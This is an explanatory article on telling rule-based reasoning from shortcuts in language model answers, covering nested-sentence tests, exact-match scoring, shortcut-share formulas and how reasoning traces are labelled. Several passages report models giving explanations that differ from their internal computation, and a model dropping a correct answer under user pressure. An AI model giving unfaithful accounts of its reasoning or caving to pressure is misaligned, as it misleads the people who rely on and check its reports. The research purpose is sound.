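# Rule-based reasoning and shortcuts in language model answers: what correct final answers do and do not show

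## What is the difference between answering by rule and answering by shortcut?

Suppose a language model, a program that learns from a vast body of text to predict what comes next, is given the sentence "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail" and asked who delivered mail. It can work out the answer from how the parts of the sentence fit together, or it can go by how the words are usually related. On most ordinary questions both methods lead to the same answer, so it is hard to tell from the answer alone which one the model used.

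In "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail", the clause "that the mailman seated" modifies "the waiter" and identifies which waiter is meant. The mailman does the seating, and the waiter gets the seat. Without the clause, the sentence reads "The waiter delivered mail". An account like this, which links each verb to who acts and who or what is acted on, is a parse. The meaning is the situation that the parse and the words together describe, in which a mailman showed a waiter to a seat and the waiter delivered some mail. So the answer is "the waiter".

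A reader who ignores the grammar and keeps only the words has a waiter, a mailman, some seating and some mail. Mailmen deliver mail, so this reader would answer "the mailman", which is wrong. The words also suggest a plausible story in which the waiter seats the mailman and the mailman delivers the mail, but that story reverses every role in the sentence.

A lexical cue and a prior both push towards that wrong answer. The cue is the word "mail", which suggests "mailman" by association, whatever the structure around it. The prior is the expectation, present before the model processes this particular sentence, that mailmen, and not waiters, deliver mail. A shortcut uses cues or priors in place of the structure the question depends on. Rule-based reasoning works out that structure and then applies a rule that holds whatever words fill it. Here the rule is that in any sentence of the form "The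 A that the B X-ed Y-ed", B did X to A, and A did Y.

The example comes from *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025), which introduces CenterBench, a test set of such nested sentences. The paper sets it beside "The cat that the dog chased meowed", which has the same structure. A model asked who meowed could answer "the cat" by parsing the sentence, or just by knowing that cats meow and dogs don't, so the correct answer doesn't show which method it used. The answer to the waiter sentence does, at least when the model gets it wrong. Researchers call two such items, with the same structure and different words, a matched pair.

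Researchers disagree about whether this difference matters. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI argues that it is more productive to discuss what models can do than how they do it. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute wants models to reach the right answer for the right reason, so that people can trust them. How much the difference matters depends largely on whether someone can check the answer by itself. A reader can check each step of a complete mathematical proof, however the model produced it. The answer "the cat" has no steps to check, so a person who relies on it is assuming that the model will also get the waiter example right.

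### Models that write before they answer

Many current language models write a good deal of text, called a reasoning trace, between the question and the final answer. A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained to write one, largely by rewarding correct final answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how, for many mathematical problems, a program can extract the final answer and compare it with the known one. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* that such a reward depends only on the answer and not on the reasoning before it. Some newer methods, such as *VeriLogic* (2026), also reward proof steps that pass a check.

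On the cat sentence, then, a reward for the final answer treats a careful parse and a lucky association alike. The trace looks like the obvious place to find out which of them occurred. It helps, but people who point to a good trace, or to a good score, often run together three different claims:

1. The trace is a valid derivation: its steps lead correctly from the question as posed to the answer.
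2. The model's answers follow the structure when the words change.
3. The model's internal computation used the structure to produce the answer.

Any of these can be true while the others are false, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

### Checking the derivation

To decide whether a trace is valid, someone has to check it against the question. Suppose the question is which animal meowed in "The cat that the dog chased meowed", and a model writes that cats meow and dogs bark, so the cat meowed. The answer is correct, but the derivation fails because it doesn't depend on how the sentence is built. The same reasoning would give the same answer for "The dog that the cat chased meowed", where the dog meowed. A valid trace would say that "that the dog chased" describes the cat, so "meowed" must go with "the cat". Researchers usually check each stage, marking the parse separately from the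 answer. When the steps are in formal logic, a program can do some of the checking, so *VeriLogic* scores the submitted proof separately from the final answer.

A reasoning trace can be valid even if the model's answer did not depend on it. Yu and colleagues describe how a model could write detailed reasoning that a third party can easily check but that has no causal link to its answer.

Psychologists faced this problem long before reasoning models existed, because they too ask people to explain how they solved something. Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, regard such reports as potentially very important evidence that a person used a rule, provided that other measurements show the reports to be reliable. In some experiments, people reported rules that they had not followed. A model's trace should likewise count as evidence of rule use only if other measurements show it to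 be reliable.

### Changing the words

No single answer can establish that a model's answers follow the structure, because that is a pattern over many questions. The test is to keep the structure and change the words. If a model applies the rule for "The A that the B X-ed Y-ed", it should do as well on sentences about waiters as on sentences about cats.

Researchers have long used this reasoning to study people. Smith, Langston and Nisbett (1992), in *The case for rules in reasoning*, proposed eight criteria for deciding whether people reason with abstract rules. A common test in this literature is whether people treat new items the same way as familiar ones. Hahn and Chater explain why this test should help distinguish rules from similarity. An animal either meets the condition of a rule such as "if something barks and is furry, then it is a dog" or doesn't, and nothing else about the animal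 matters, including whether anyone has seen it before. Someone judging by similarity instead groups a new animal with the remembered animal it most resembles, and resemblance is a matter of degree that depends on all the animal's details.

If a model does well on the sentence about cats in a matched pair but badly on the one about waiters, its answers depend on something besides the structure. Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that such a model must be using semantic shortcuts instead of understanding the structure. That seems too strong. The model might try to parse every sentence but make more mistakes when the words rarely appear together, or it might complete the parse and then reject the result because it seems absurd. In either case, the model still uses the structure, but the words interfere.

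Correct answers on both sentences also don't prove that a model parsed them. "The waiter" is the correct answer, but it is also the first noun in the sentence, so a model that answers with the first noun would get both the cat and the waiter right without parsing either sentence. Asking who seated the waiter helps little, because the question names the waiter and leaves only the mailman as an answer. Such shortcuts are harder to rely on when sentences include more people and there are several questions about each sentence. Hahn and Chater conclude from the human experiments that evidence against either rules or similarity gives only limited support to the other, because these are not the only possibilities.

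### Looking inside

Even if a model answered correctly for every choice of words, the third claim would remain open, at least in principle. Hahn and Chater distinguish behaviour that a rule merely describes from behaviour that comes from following the rule, which requires a representation of the rule to be among the causes. Their examples are the planets, which move as Newton's laws describe without representing those laws, and a motorist who stops at a red light because she knows the regulation.

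By their strict criteria, the standard neural networks of the 1990s neither followed rules nor judged by similarity, because nothing in them matched a new item against stored knowledge. Whether this also applies to today's language models is debatable, but the third claim does not depend on it. That claim requires only that the model represents the relevant structure, such as who did what to whom, and that the answer depends on that representation.

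Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, examined how four models represent sentences. Overall, the similarity between two representations reflected how similar the sentences were in syntax, not whether the same party was acting in both, which is what people go by when they judge similarity. Yet some attention heads, the components that move information between words, captured the roles robustly. This shows that the information is available in the model, but not that the model relies on it when it answers a question.

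To show that a model relies on an internal representation, researchers change the representation and see whether the output changes too. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports such an experiment on sentences that readers tend to misread at first. Given the opening "While Anna dressed the baby", most readers assume that Anna dressed the baby, and have to revise that reading if the next words are "played in the crib". The paper identifies internal features that detect subjects, objects and the ends of clauses. Turning the subject detectors up and the object detectors off at the final noun, and adjusting the end-of-clause detectors, reversed the model's usual preference between the two readings. Doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen features had no such effect. This comparison is needed because a large enough disturbance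 to a network might change its output regardless of which features were altered.

An intervention can also show that a model computed an answer differently from how it says it did. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. The model correctly gave 95 as the sum of 36 and 59. When asked how it got the answer, it described the valid school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Inside the model, the researchers found one pathway that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit, which combined to give 95. The model wrote its explanation after the answer, so the explanation was not strictly a reasoning trace, but a trace may likewise contain a correct derivation that the model did not use to reach its answer.

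Evidence of this sort is hard to gather and incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, without claiming to show how widespread those mechanisms are. An intervention on one question does not show how the model answers the next, so the test with changed words is still needed.

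### Using both at once

A model can use both a rule and a shortcut on the same question. The clearest example again comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who gave a model the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". It answered "Austin". A model could reach that answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or in one, because Dallas and Austin so often appear together. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal features for Texas and activated those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the answer depended on the intermediate step. But they also found that this two-step reasoning "coexists alongside" shortcut reasoning when the model answers this question.

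Similarly, people who know English grammar perfectly well sometimes take "The dog was bitten by the man" to mean that the dog bit the man. *Is Passive Syntax Semantically Constrained?* describes a study by the psychologist Fernanda Ferreira in which participants reversed the roles in implausible sentences of this type on about 25% of trials. *The Principle of Least Effort and Comprehension of Spoken Sentences* reports that listeners misinterpret implausible sentences more often than plausible ones, especially when the syntax is complex.

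Ferreira and colleagues proposed a theory, good-enough processing, to explain such mistakes. It holds that people analyse a sentence only as far as the task requires. *Good-enough processing, home language proficiency, cognitive skills, and task effects* describes a version in which a slow route based on grammar and a quick route based on experience run at the same time, and the quick one sometimes determines the interpretation. How much of ordinary reading works this way is unsettled. In *Good enough processing*, Frances (2024) reviewed 531 works that cited the original proposal, found only 21 that directly tested its main claims on healthy adults, and judged the evidence mixed.

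Plausibility influences how human readers interpret sentences, so a model can show the same influence and still grasp grammar. A reasonable test is how often the model chooses the plausible reading when the grammar contradicts it, and whether it does so more often as the sentences get harder.

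## What does an exact-match score measure, and what does it hide?

Many published test scores for language models come from exact match. A program compares the model's final answer with a reference answer and counts it as correct if the two are equal, usually after minor adjustments to spelling and form. The program does not check the reasoning trace. This makes scoring easy and repeatable, but the score depends on how well the program finds and compares answers, and even a perfect comparison does not show how the model reached its answer.

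### From a response to a mark

The program must first find the answer in the model's response. In mathematics, researchers often tell the model to put its final answer in a box, and the program looks for the box. The scorer in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) takes the last box if there are several, in case the model revised its answer. For multiple choice, the program looks for an option letter. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) describes rules that look for a letter followed by punctuation or, if there is none, a letter alone on the first line. The rules found no letter in 1.5% of 345,600 responses, and the scorer marked all of these wrong.

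Extraction also fails when a response reaches its length limit before the model gives a final answer. In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026) at first limited responses to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and GPT-4o scored 44% on one set of logic problems. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it scored 100%.

Next comes the comparison. For CenterBench, the test of nested sentences, Madhusudan and colleagues try several comparisons in turn:

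1. The program strips labels such as "Answer:", puts both answers in lower case and checks whether they are identical.
2. If they differ and the question asks who did something, it removes "the", "a" or "an" and checks again. If they still differ, the answer is wrong.
3. For other questions, it reduces words to their base forms, so that "chased" matches "chase". A hand-made table covers verbs such as "neigh" that the software doesn't know.
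4. If nothing has matched, a small language model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The program accepts the answer if the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, is at least 0.9.

The last step is no longer strictly exact match. It exists because answers can be worded differently and mean the same thing, as with "the truck hit the car, the car bumped the bicycle" and "the truck hitting the car which led to the car bumping the bicycle".

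The researchers checked the marks for all the plausible sentences by hand and agreed with the program 98.95% of the time. Most of the program's mistakes were correct answers that it rejected for being too short. For example, when asked what the doctor did, a model answered "cross-examined", and the program marked it wrong because the reference was "cross-examine the lawyer". *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) points out that exact match can penalize a model for departing from the annotator's conventions even when the model has read the sentence correctly.

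Other scorers do much worse. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote reference answers to mathematics problems in ways that could not change their meaning, then ran them through four widely used checkers, two of which were settings of the same library. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. In one setting, spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, so adding a full stop to a correct expression could get it marked wrong.

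Rule-based checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that almost everything these checkers accept is correct, but that on average they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers. They also cite *TinyV* (2025), which examined about 226,000 responses that a checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct, based on agreement between two language models. Checkers can also accept wrong answers. One of Xin's four checkers allows an error of 0.01%, so it accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000.

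Falling back on similarity brings the opposite risk, accepting wrong answers. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) gives the example of two instructions that differ in whether to "withhold" or "administer" a study drug. Their cosine similarity was 0.9608, which would pass CenterBench's cutoff, although Frias used a different embedding model. An off-the-shelf answer grader with a cutoff of 0.8 accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the embedding model. Frias's test sets are small and deliberately hard, so these rates don't carry over to ordinary tests. But a test of who did what to whom has to distinguish sentences like "the mailman seated the waiter" and "the waiter seated the mailman", which contain exactly the same words. CenterBench avoids some of this risk by never using similarity on questions that ask who acted.

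Better matching can fix much of this. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the reference answer and asked it only whether a response matched. On hard mathematics problems, even a small model agreed almost perfectly with a rule-based checker (0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement), though this method still compares only answers.

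### Four cases and two marks

An answer can be right or wrong, and so can the reasoning in the trace, which gives four cases:

| | Valid reasoning | Flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | Marked correct | Marked correct (spurious success) |
| **Wrong answer** | Marked wrong | Marked wrong |

Exact match gives the same score to both cases in each row. Whether a correct answer reached through flawed steps counts as a scoring error depends on what the score is for. Gupta and Joshi note that such an answer becomes a false positive when the aim is to reward valid reasoning.

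*Right Answers, Wrong Reasons*, a 2026 workshop paper, tried to assess answers and reasoning separately. A model attempted 160 puzzles from ConceptARC three times each. Each puzzle shows three examples of how a grid changes and asks for the same change to a new grid, as *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025) explains. A second model read only the reasoning trace and scored whether it showed an understanding of the concept. In 38% of the 480 attempts, the first model gave a right answer with flawed reasoning or a wrong answer with sound reasoning.

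The 38% combines both kinds of mismatch, correct answers with unsound reasoning and wrong answers with sound reasoning. If the model had got 60% of the answers right, its reasoning could have been sound in anywhere from 22% to 98% of attempts. The low end assumes every mismatch was of the first kind, and the high end assumes every mismatch was of the second. The 38% also depends on how accurately one judge model assessed the traces. Still, unless that judge was very poor, the answers were an unreliable guide to the reasoning on individual puzzles.

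### How much of a score comes from structure?

A simple model of the score makes the problem more precise. Suppose a model answers a share *s* of the items by structure and gets all of those right. It answers the rest by a shortcut, which gives the right answer with probability *h*. On 100 items, it gets 100*s* right by structure. Of the other 100(1 − *s*), it gets a fraction *h* right. So its expected accuracy *A*, the share of all items it gets right, is

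*A* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*h*

Two invented models both score 80% on a test of 100 items. The first answers 75 items by structure and uses a poor shortcut on the other 25, getting 5 of them right (*s* = 0.75, *h* = 0.2). The second answers only 20 by structure and goes by what usually happens in the world on the other 80, getting 60 of them right (*s* = 0.2, *h* = 0.75).

It is no accident that the two numbers swap places. A model gets an item wrong only if it uses the shortcut and the shortcut fails, so

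1 − *A* = (1 − *s*)(1 − *h*)

and exchanging *s* and *h* changes nothing. A score of 80% is compatible with any value of *s* from 0 to 0.8.

More items of the same kind would measure *A* more precisely but leave *s* just as uncertain. *Beyond Local Accuracy* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. Suppose a model answers in one of several listed ways. A test can establish whether the model has some property only if any two ways that differ in that property produce different responses to at least one item. If they don't, only a different kind of item can help.

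Luo and colleagues also asked two models logic questions and then edited the questions. The models got 62% of the originals right. In only 32% of cases, they also got the right answer after an edit that changed the correct answer and kept their answer after an edit that didn't matter. This gap is less damning than it looks, because the second figure requires several good responses to the same question. If a model got 62% of the originals and 62% of the changed versions right, and its errors were unrelated, it would get both right only 38% of the time.

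To estimate *s*, researchers can use two sets of items on which the shortcut succeeds at different rates, *h*₁ and *h*₂:

*A*₁ = *s* + (1 − *s*)*h*₁

*A*₂ = *s* + (1 − *s*)*h*₂

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *A*₁ − *A*₂ = (1 − *s*)(*h*₁ − *h*₂), and therefore

*s* = 1 − (*A*₁ − *A*₂) / (*h*₁ − *h*₂)

In the simplest case, the shortcut always fails on the second set, so *h*₂ is 0 and *A*₂ equals *s*. The two invented models, which both scored 80% on the first test, would then score 75% and 20% on the second. Even researchers who don't know *h*₁ and *h*₂ can tell that the share of items answered by shortcut is at least as large as the drop in score, because *h*₁ and *h*₂ can't differ by more than 1. For the second model, the drop is 60 points and the true shortcut share is 80%.

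CenterBench's plausible and implausible sentences are two such sets, though *h* isn't zero on the implausible ones. Some questions, such as how many entities a sentence contains, don't depend on plausibility.

The calculation assumes that *s* is the same for both sets. If odd combinations of words make a sentence harder to parse, *s* is lower on the second set, and the calculation exaggerates how much the model relies on shortcuts when the words are ordinary. The researchers must also identify the right shortcut. If they assume that *h*₂ is 0 but the model just picks the first noun, they will credit it with parsing it never did.

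Working from structure does not guarantee a right answer either. If it succeeds only a fraction *r* of the time, the formula becomes *A* = *sr* + (1 − *s*)*h*. On a test set where the shortcut always fails, *h* is zero and the score gives only the product *sr*. A model that always parses but makes many mistakes can then get the same score as one that rarely parses but does so without mistakes. Finally, the formula puts each item under one method or the other, but a model can use both at once, as in the Dallas example.

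### What makes a shortcut pay

The simplest way to raise *h* is to offer few answer options. Blind guessing succeeds half the time on true/false questions and a quarter of the time with four options. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a standard curve from psychometrics, the study of tests for people, that allows for this. The success rate of the weakest test-takers levels off at the probability of guessing correctly, which is 0.2 for five options, instead of at zero.

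Solving the mixture formula for *s* gives a correction for guessing:

*s* = (*A* − *h*) / (1 − *h*)

With four options, correcting for guessing lowers a score of 70% to 60%. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found that four of the six benchmarks in one of its analyses already included some correction of this sort.

Corrections based on the number of options assume that a model without the right method guesses at random, but it may do better. Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, a widely used set of four-option exam questions, where chance is 25%. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, so chance is only 10%. A language model wrote MMLU-Pro's extra wrong options, which may have made them easier to spot. A score of 70% on MMLU-Pro corresponds to an *s* of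 0.67 if *h* is 0.10, but 0.49 if *h* is 0.41.

The value 0.41 does not fit every model, though. The same small model got only 23% on MMLU-Pro without the special training, and a model that can exploit the options may not do so when it also has the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) adds that reasoning models shown only the options sometimes work out what the question must have been, which takes more than spotting a simple cue.

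Another remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and let the model abstain. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) discusses this and other scoring rules. The penalty should deter blind guesses, but not shortcut answers to which the model assigns a very high probability.

Skewed answers also raise *h*. If 90 of 100 correct answers are "no", a model that always answers "no" scores 90%. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?*, found an example of this. They gave five models 300 arithmetic word problems and 300 deduction problems, each as a short-answer, multiple-choice and true/false question. A program marked the final answers, and trained students marked the reasoning.

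On the true/false arithmetic questions, Google's small Gemma 7B model scored 98% when the correct answer was "True" and 10% when it was "False". It would have looked nearly perfect on a test with only true statements and scored about 54% on a balanced one. Its reasoning was correct on 57% of the true items, so it answered at least 41% of them correctly despite flawed reasoning.

The multiple-choice format could also hide good reasoning. When the correct option in an arithmetic question was "Something else", GPT-3.5 reasoned correctly 80% of the time but chose that option only 17% of the time. Models often picked the number closest to their own result instead.

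These models date from 2024 or earlier. For the short-answer questions, Song and colleagues set reasoning accuracy equal to answer accuracy, so those questions provide no evidence about spurious success. Each student marked different responses, so we can't tell from the study how often two markers would have agreed. But careless marking is unlikely to explain gaps as large as Gemma's and GPT-3.5's.

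### Sound reasoning, wrong answer

Rao and colleagues found a purer example of good reasoning with a bad answer in their Novel Operator Test. A Boolean operator, such as AND, takes two true/false values and returns one. The test defines each operator by a truth table, which lists the result for every combination of inputs. Four operators have familiar names and four have invented ones, such as BLIF, which returns true only when the first input is true and the second is false. A ninth, ZENT, has the same truth table as the familiar XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. Each problem applies one operator 1 to 10 times in a chain, so at depth 3 a model must work out ((A BLIF B) BLIF C) BLIF D.

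The researchers tested five models, with 50 problems for each operator at each depth. The new name alone made little difference. At depth 5, no model did significantly better on XOR than on ZENT. At depths 8 and 9, Llama 3.1 70B scored 28 points lower on the other four invented operators than on the familiar ones. It still got at least 92% on ZENT, so the unfamiliar logic seems to have been harder for it than the unfamiliar names.

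At depth 5, GPT-4o scored 99.5% on both the familiar and the invented operators, but used an average of 141 tokens on the familiar ones and 343 on the invented ones. It answered AND and OR problems with a single token. Rao and colleagues take this as retrieval without reasoning, but the test can't establish that. A chain of ANDs is true only if every input is true, which a model could check without working through the steps. A model could also score about 98% on these chains by always answering "False", because a depth-5 chain has six randomly chosen inputs, which are all true only one time in 64.

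Claude Sonnet 4 got 31 of 450 problems wrong at depth 7. In all 31, every step was correct and the last one gave "True", but the model answered "False". When the researchers showed these traces to Claude in new conversations and asked what value the last step had computed, it answered correctly every time. In a second batch of 300 problems, a program confirmed the same pattern in all 34 errors. The errors disappeared when the prompt made the model write out each truth-table lookup. Chains that mixed operators produced 19 errors, 17 of this kind.

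It is unclear why depth 7 is special. The researchers suggest that chains of this length are the first to strain the model's ability to extract the answer, and that it becomes more careful with longer ones, but this is a guess. The effect may be peculiar to one model. Llama's errors at depth 9 look different. On one invented operator, its wrong answers averaged 2 tokens and its right ones 340, so the wrong ones contained hardly any reasoning.

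Under pressure, a model can also give a final answer that differs from the one in its reasoning trace. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) examined conversations in which a model abandoned a correct answer after being pushed to reconsider. On two sets of questions, the reasoning trace of Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, still reached the correct option in about half of the first such reversals. The study's judge reported only which option the trace reached, so the steps leading there may not have been valid.

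On a test designed to defeat a shortcut, a model that reasons well but states the wrong answer gets the same exact-match score as one that took the shortcut. Someone has to read the reasoning traces to tell them apart.

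## How is a reasoning trace divided into stages and labelled?

A single mark for a whole reasoning trace would leave out most of what a reader can learn from it. A model can misread the sentence, read it correctly but reason badly, or do both well and then write down the wrong answer, and stage labels record which of these happened. Easy traces are simple to label, but harder ones require several choices, and these choices differ between published studies.

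### The procedure

Suppose the sentence is "The bicycle that the car that the truck hit bumped fell over" and the question is "What fell over?" An annotator, who may be a person or a language model, goes through six steps:

1. Decide which stages a correct solution needs. Here they are the parse, the meaning, the application of a rule and the final answer.
2. Write down the correct version of each stage. The parse is that the truck hit the car, the car bumped the bicycle, and the bicycle fell over. The meaning is a chain of collisions that ends with the bicycle on the ground. The rule is that the subject of "fell over" answers the question, so the answer is "the bicycle".
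3. Cut the trace into segments that each make one claim or one inference.
4. Match each segment to a stage.
5. Label each segment as right or wrong, and then each stage.
6. Record the first wrong segment.

Annotators should write a correct solution before they read the trace, so that a fluent explanation doesn't sway them. They should also check any reference answer that came with the question. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, labelled traces on physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard published test. Of the 99 questions they reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or made no physical sense.

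Dividing a trace into steps takes some judgement. Yeadon and colleagues avoided the problem by telling the models to number their own steps. Many researchers split traces at blank lines, but Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, object that this breaks up connected thoughts. They removed all the line breaks and had a language model divide the text by meaning. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in *AudioProcessBench*, a test of reasoning about sound recordings, with strict instructions that the segments reproduce the trace word for word and in order, usually in 5 to 12 pieces. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) divided traces more finely, into single claims, because one sentence can contain several. For example, "The truck hit the bicycle and the car bumped it" makes one false claim and one true one.

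Segment length affects some results. Splitting a long correct segment in two lowers the share of segments that are wrong, even though the model made just as many mistakes. Whether the whole parse is correct doesn't depend on where the trace is split, so stage labels are easier to compare across studies.

Knowing the right answer can bias annotators. An annotator who sees that the trace correctly ends with "the bicycle" may excuse an earlier false claim as careless wording. Zhao and colleagues give their annotators the answer but forbid them to use it to justify a step.

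### One trace, labelled

Here is an invented trace for the bicycle question.

| | Segment | Stage | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The sentence mentions a bicycle, a car and a truck. | Parse | Right |
| 2 | The truck hit the bicycle. | Parse | Wrong: the truck hit the car |
| 3 | The car bumped the bicycle. | Parse | Right |
| 4 | So two vehicles struck the bicycle. | Meaning | Wrong: follows from segment 2 |
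| 5 | A truck would knock a bicycle over, so the bicycle must be what fell. | Rule | Wrong: goes by what trucks usually do, not by the subject of "fell over" |
| 6 | Answer: the bicycle. | Final answer | Right |

A stage is wrong if any of its segments is wrong, so the parse, the meaning and the application of the rule are all wrong here, although the final answer is right. The first error is segment 2. Exact match marks the trace correct, but it is a spurious success because the answer depends on segment 5, which depends on the false claim that the truck hit the bicycle. The same reasoning would probably also give "the bicycle" for "The truck that the car that the bicycle hit bumped fell over", where the truck fell.

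If segment 5 instead read "The subject of 'fell over' is 'the bicycle', so the bicycle fell," the trace would still contain the false claim about the truck, but the answer would no longer depend on it.

### Hard cases

Researchers disagree about how to label a false claim that nothing depends on. Zhao and colleagues count a false claim as an error only if a later step towards the answer relies on it or it appears in the answer. Otherwise they label the step correct. Yeadon and colleagues count any false claim about the problem, the physics or the trace's own earlier reasoning. They don't ask whether the claim mattered, because that would require a second and less reliable judgement. The changed bicycle trace therefore contains an error under Yeadon and colleagues' rules but not under Zhao and colleagues'.

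Annotators can keep both pieces of information by labelling the segment wrong and noting separately whether the answer depends on it. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) links each step to its premises, the smallest set of earlier steps needed to check it. Language models identified errors 6 to 16 percentage points more accurately when they checked each step against its premises alone. Following the links back from the answer also reveals every step that supports it. In the changed trace, no chain of links runs from the answer back to segment 2, so the parse is wrong but the trace is not a spurious success. The links show only what the text offers as support, which may not be what produced the answer inside the model.

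Segment 4 raises another problem because it follows correctly from an earlier mistake. If the truck and the car had both struck the bicycle, then two vehicles would have struck it, so the inference is valid even though the claim is false. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) avoids this problem by discarding everything after the first wrong step. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels the whole trace up to each point instead of the separate steps, so once an error occurs, every longer stretch is also labelled wrong. Both conventions suit a search for the first error, but neither can represent a trace that recovers from an error.

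Zhao and colleagues label a later step wrong if it uses an earlier error to advance the argument, but not if it only restates the current state of the argument. Mukherjee and colleagues use a separate label, "accumulation error", for a step that follows validly from a wrong premise. This seems better because it avoids counting one mistake several times. The bicycle trace has three wrong segments but only two original mistakes, the misparse in segment 2 and segment 5's appeal to what trucks usually do.

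Models also correct themselves. Suppose segment 2 were followed by "No, the truck hit the car", and the rest of the trace used the corrected version. Segment 2 is still labelled wrong, as the labelling instructions in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) require even when the final answer is right. The correction is labelled right, under a rule that Yang and colleagues call "error cessation". The label for the whole parse should follow the version that the answer uses, so here the parse is labelled right. A study that counts traces with any false claim would include this trace, but a study of spurious success should exclude it.

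An idea that a trace tries out without asserting, such as "Perhaps the truck hit the bicycle", is not yet a mistake, and Berdoz and colleagues mark such claims as tentative. Yeadon and colleagues likewise accept a trace that tests an approach and drops it, unless it contains a false statement along the way. In their pilot study, exploratory reasoning caused more disagreement than anything else.

The treatment of corrections matters for automatic checkers too. Yang and colleagues tested three process reward models, which are trained to score the steps of a solution, on solutions with correct final answers. Some of these solutions contained mistakes that the solver had later fixed. One checker accepted 79% of the solutions without mistakes but only 27% of those with corrected mistakes. For the best checker, the figures were 98% and 88%. Yang and colleagues treat the lower acceptance of corrected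 solutions as a weakness of checkers trained on labels that stop at the first error. That is true if the checker should judge where the solution ends up, but a checker meant to report any wrong step is correct to reject them.

A trace may also leave a stage out. If the model writes only "The bicycle fell over", an annotator can't tell how it understood the two collisions. Yeadon and colleagues don't count a missing justification as an error by itself, but they do count a skipped derivation if the next step is wrong. By contrast, *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues, 2025) treats a right conclusion from incomplete premises as a kind of error. Annotators can avoid choosing between these rules by using a third label, "not stated". Studies that use it should report how often it occurs, because otherwise a model could seem to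 make fewer parsing mistakes just by writing less.

Finally, a trace can take a valid route that is not in the reference. An example is "Everything between 'the bicycle' and 'fell over' describes the bicycle, so the bicycle fell over." This is a good derivation even though it never mentions who hit whom, but an annotator who demands the full reference parse would mark it incomplete. Annotators can avoid this by checking whether each claim is true and whether the conclusion follows, and by requiring only the parts of the parse that the question needs.

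Accepting only one route to a solution can reject many correct answers. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models planning problems, such as rearranging stacks of blocks, and used a program to run each plan and check whether it reached the goal. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, produced a working plan in 25.6% of attempts but matched the single reference plan in only 15.2%. Requiring a match would have counted about two in five of its working plans as failures.

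### From labels to rates

Suppose annotators label 100 invented traces, with these results:

| | Right parse | Wrong parse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| **Wrong answer** | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| **Total** | 69 | 31 | 100 |

To keep things simple, assume that all 16 correct answers with a wrong parse rest on that mistake, and that the other 64 correct answers have valid traces. Several measures follow:

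| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer accuracy | 80/100 | 80% |
| Parse accuracy | 69/100 | 69% |
| Correct answers with valid traces, as a share of all traces | 64/100 | 64% |
| Spurious successes, as a share of correct answers | 16/80 | 20% |
| Misparsed traces that still end correctly | 16/31 | 52% |
| Correctly parsed traces that end correctly | 64/69 | 93% |

The 20% and the 52% come from the same 16 traces. The 20% is the figure to use when judging whether the reasoning behind a correct answer is sound. The 52% is the chance that a misparse still leads to a correct answer, and it depends heavily on the questions. A model that misreads a sentence as saying the truck hit the bicycle can still correctly answer what fell over, but it will probably fail if asked what the truck hit. Adding more questions like the second one would lower the 52% even if the model parsed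 exactly as before.

Both figures are imprecise because there are so few traces. If these 100 were a random sample, the 95% confidence intervals would be roughly 13% to 30% for the first figure and 35% to 68% for the second.

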